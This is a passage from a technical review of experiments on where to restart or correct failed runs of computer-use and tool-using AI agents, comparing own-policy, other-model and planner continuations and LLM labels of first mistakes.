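In *Lost in Recovery*, an October 2026 study of agents that operate a computer by mouse and keyboard, Bang, Park and colleagues varied the restart point and kept the agent's own policy. They took tasks that the agent EvoCUA-32B had failed and used a language model to find its first error in each. The agent then tried again from the beginning, the step before the error, a random earlier step, or a step that a language model recommended.

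Restarting from any of the three later points worked better than restarting from the beginning. The advantage was largest when the agent had few attempts and shrank as the number of attempts rose to five. Restarting from a random earlier step also beat starting over, so the benefit may come from keeping good early work rather than from finding the mistake. No restart included a replacement action, so the results compare the agent's prospects at different points but don't measure what any single action contributed.

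In this experiment, the researchers restored the earlier state for the agent. In another, they pushed agents off course and left them to return to the earlier state themselves. EvoCUA-32B did so less than 1% of the time. Explicitly telling agents to go back raised recovery rates by an average of 17.86 percentage points across the models and systems tested. A real agent may therefore never undo an error that a perfect agent would. The regret of such an error may be close to 0, even though the error makes the agent fail the whole task under own-policy continuation.

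Bang and colleagues also used recorded-action replay to check whether an agent had really restored an earlier state. They repeated the remaining actions of a successful run from the restored state. If the task then succeeded, any hidden settings that those actions depended on must have been right too, which a matching screenshot cannot guarantee.

### The same corrections under several continuations

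Liao and Liang make the most direct comparison, holding both the failed runs and the replacement actions fixed. After each replacement, they let the original agent finish the run with or without random sampling, had another model finish it, or used a planner to check whether the task was still solvable. They then measured how much each method's highest-rated replacement helped the original agent in separate runs.

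The table shows what happened when another model finished the runs. "Possible gain" is how much more the original agent's success or reward improved with replacements chosen using its own continuations than with random ones. "Loss" is how much of that gain disappeared when the replacements were chosen using the other model's continuations.

| Tasks | Failed agent | Model that finished the runs | Possible gain | Loss |
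|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household (ALFWorld) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.71 | 0.25 |
| Household (ALFWorld) | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.71 | 0.07 |
| Online shopping (WebShop) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Customer service (τ²-bench) | Qwen3.5-2B | Qwen3.5-4B | 0.10 | 0.03 |

More continuations did not make up for using the wrong model. In the household tasks, twenty continuations by the 14B model were no more useful than two by the agent itself. The loss was even larger, at 0.55 to 0.60, when retrained versions of the 7B agent finished its runs. When the old agent finished the retrained versions' runs, the loss was only 0.02 to 0.05, although the possible gain was also small, at 0.10 to 0.17. Outdated scores did less harm here than in the coding example, where retraining reversed the verdict on the rewrite.

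The planner was a good guide to which action the agent should take, but not to which step to correct when the agent would make its own decisions afterwards. In 29 of 30 household failures that Liao and Liang had selected because some correction helped, the planner's next action was the best replacement. But the gain from the best replacement depended heavily on the step, differing by 0.51 on average across the three steps they tested in each run. Always using the planner's action at the earliest of those steps lost 0.14. Choosing the replacement that left the task solvable with the most steps to spare lost 0.28.

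These losses show that the continuation affects which correction an analyst should choose, but they do not measure how blame shifts across every step of a run. The household tasks have no irreversible actions, so a perfect agent can recover from most positions, and optimal continuation hardly distinguishes between steps. Liao and Liang's methods did not include doing nothing or repeating the recorded actions.

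Choosing the blamed step by reading a log gives different answers again. In Shen and colleagues' coding experiments, four language models marked the first mistake in 47 failed runs. Of their 162 labels, 67 came before the largest drop in the agent's chance of success, 88 came after it, and only seven matched it. The labels are therefore a poor guide to own-policy scores. But the continuation may not be the reason, because the models were asked for the first mistake, not the largest drop.

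No experiment described here takes one set of failed runs and scores the same replacements at every step under own-policy, optimal and reference continuations, as well as recorded-action replay. Canale and Soulis's simulated shop would suit this experiment because it can restore any state exactly and already has a solver that completes every task from the start. The solver would also have to work from the states that failed agents leave behind, where some customers already have the wrong refund.
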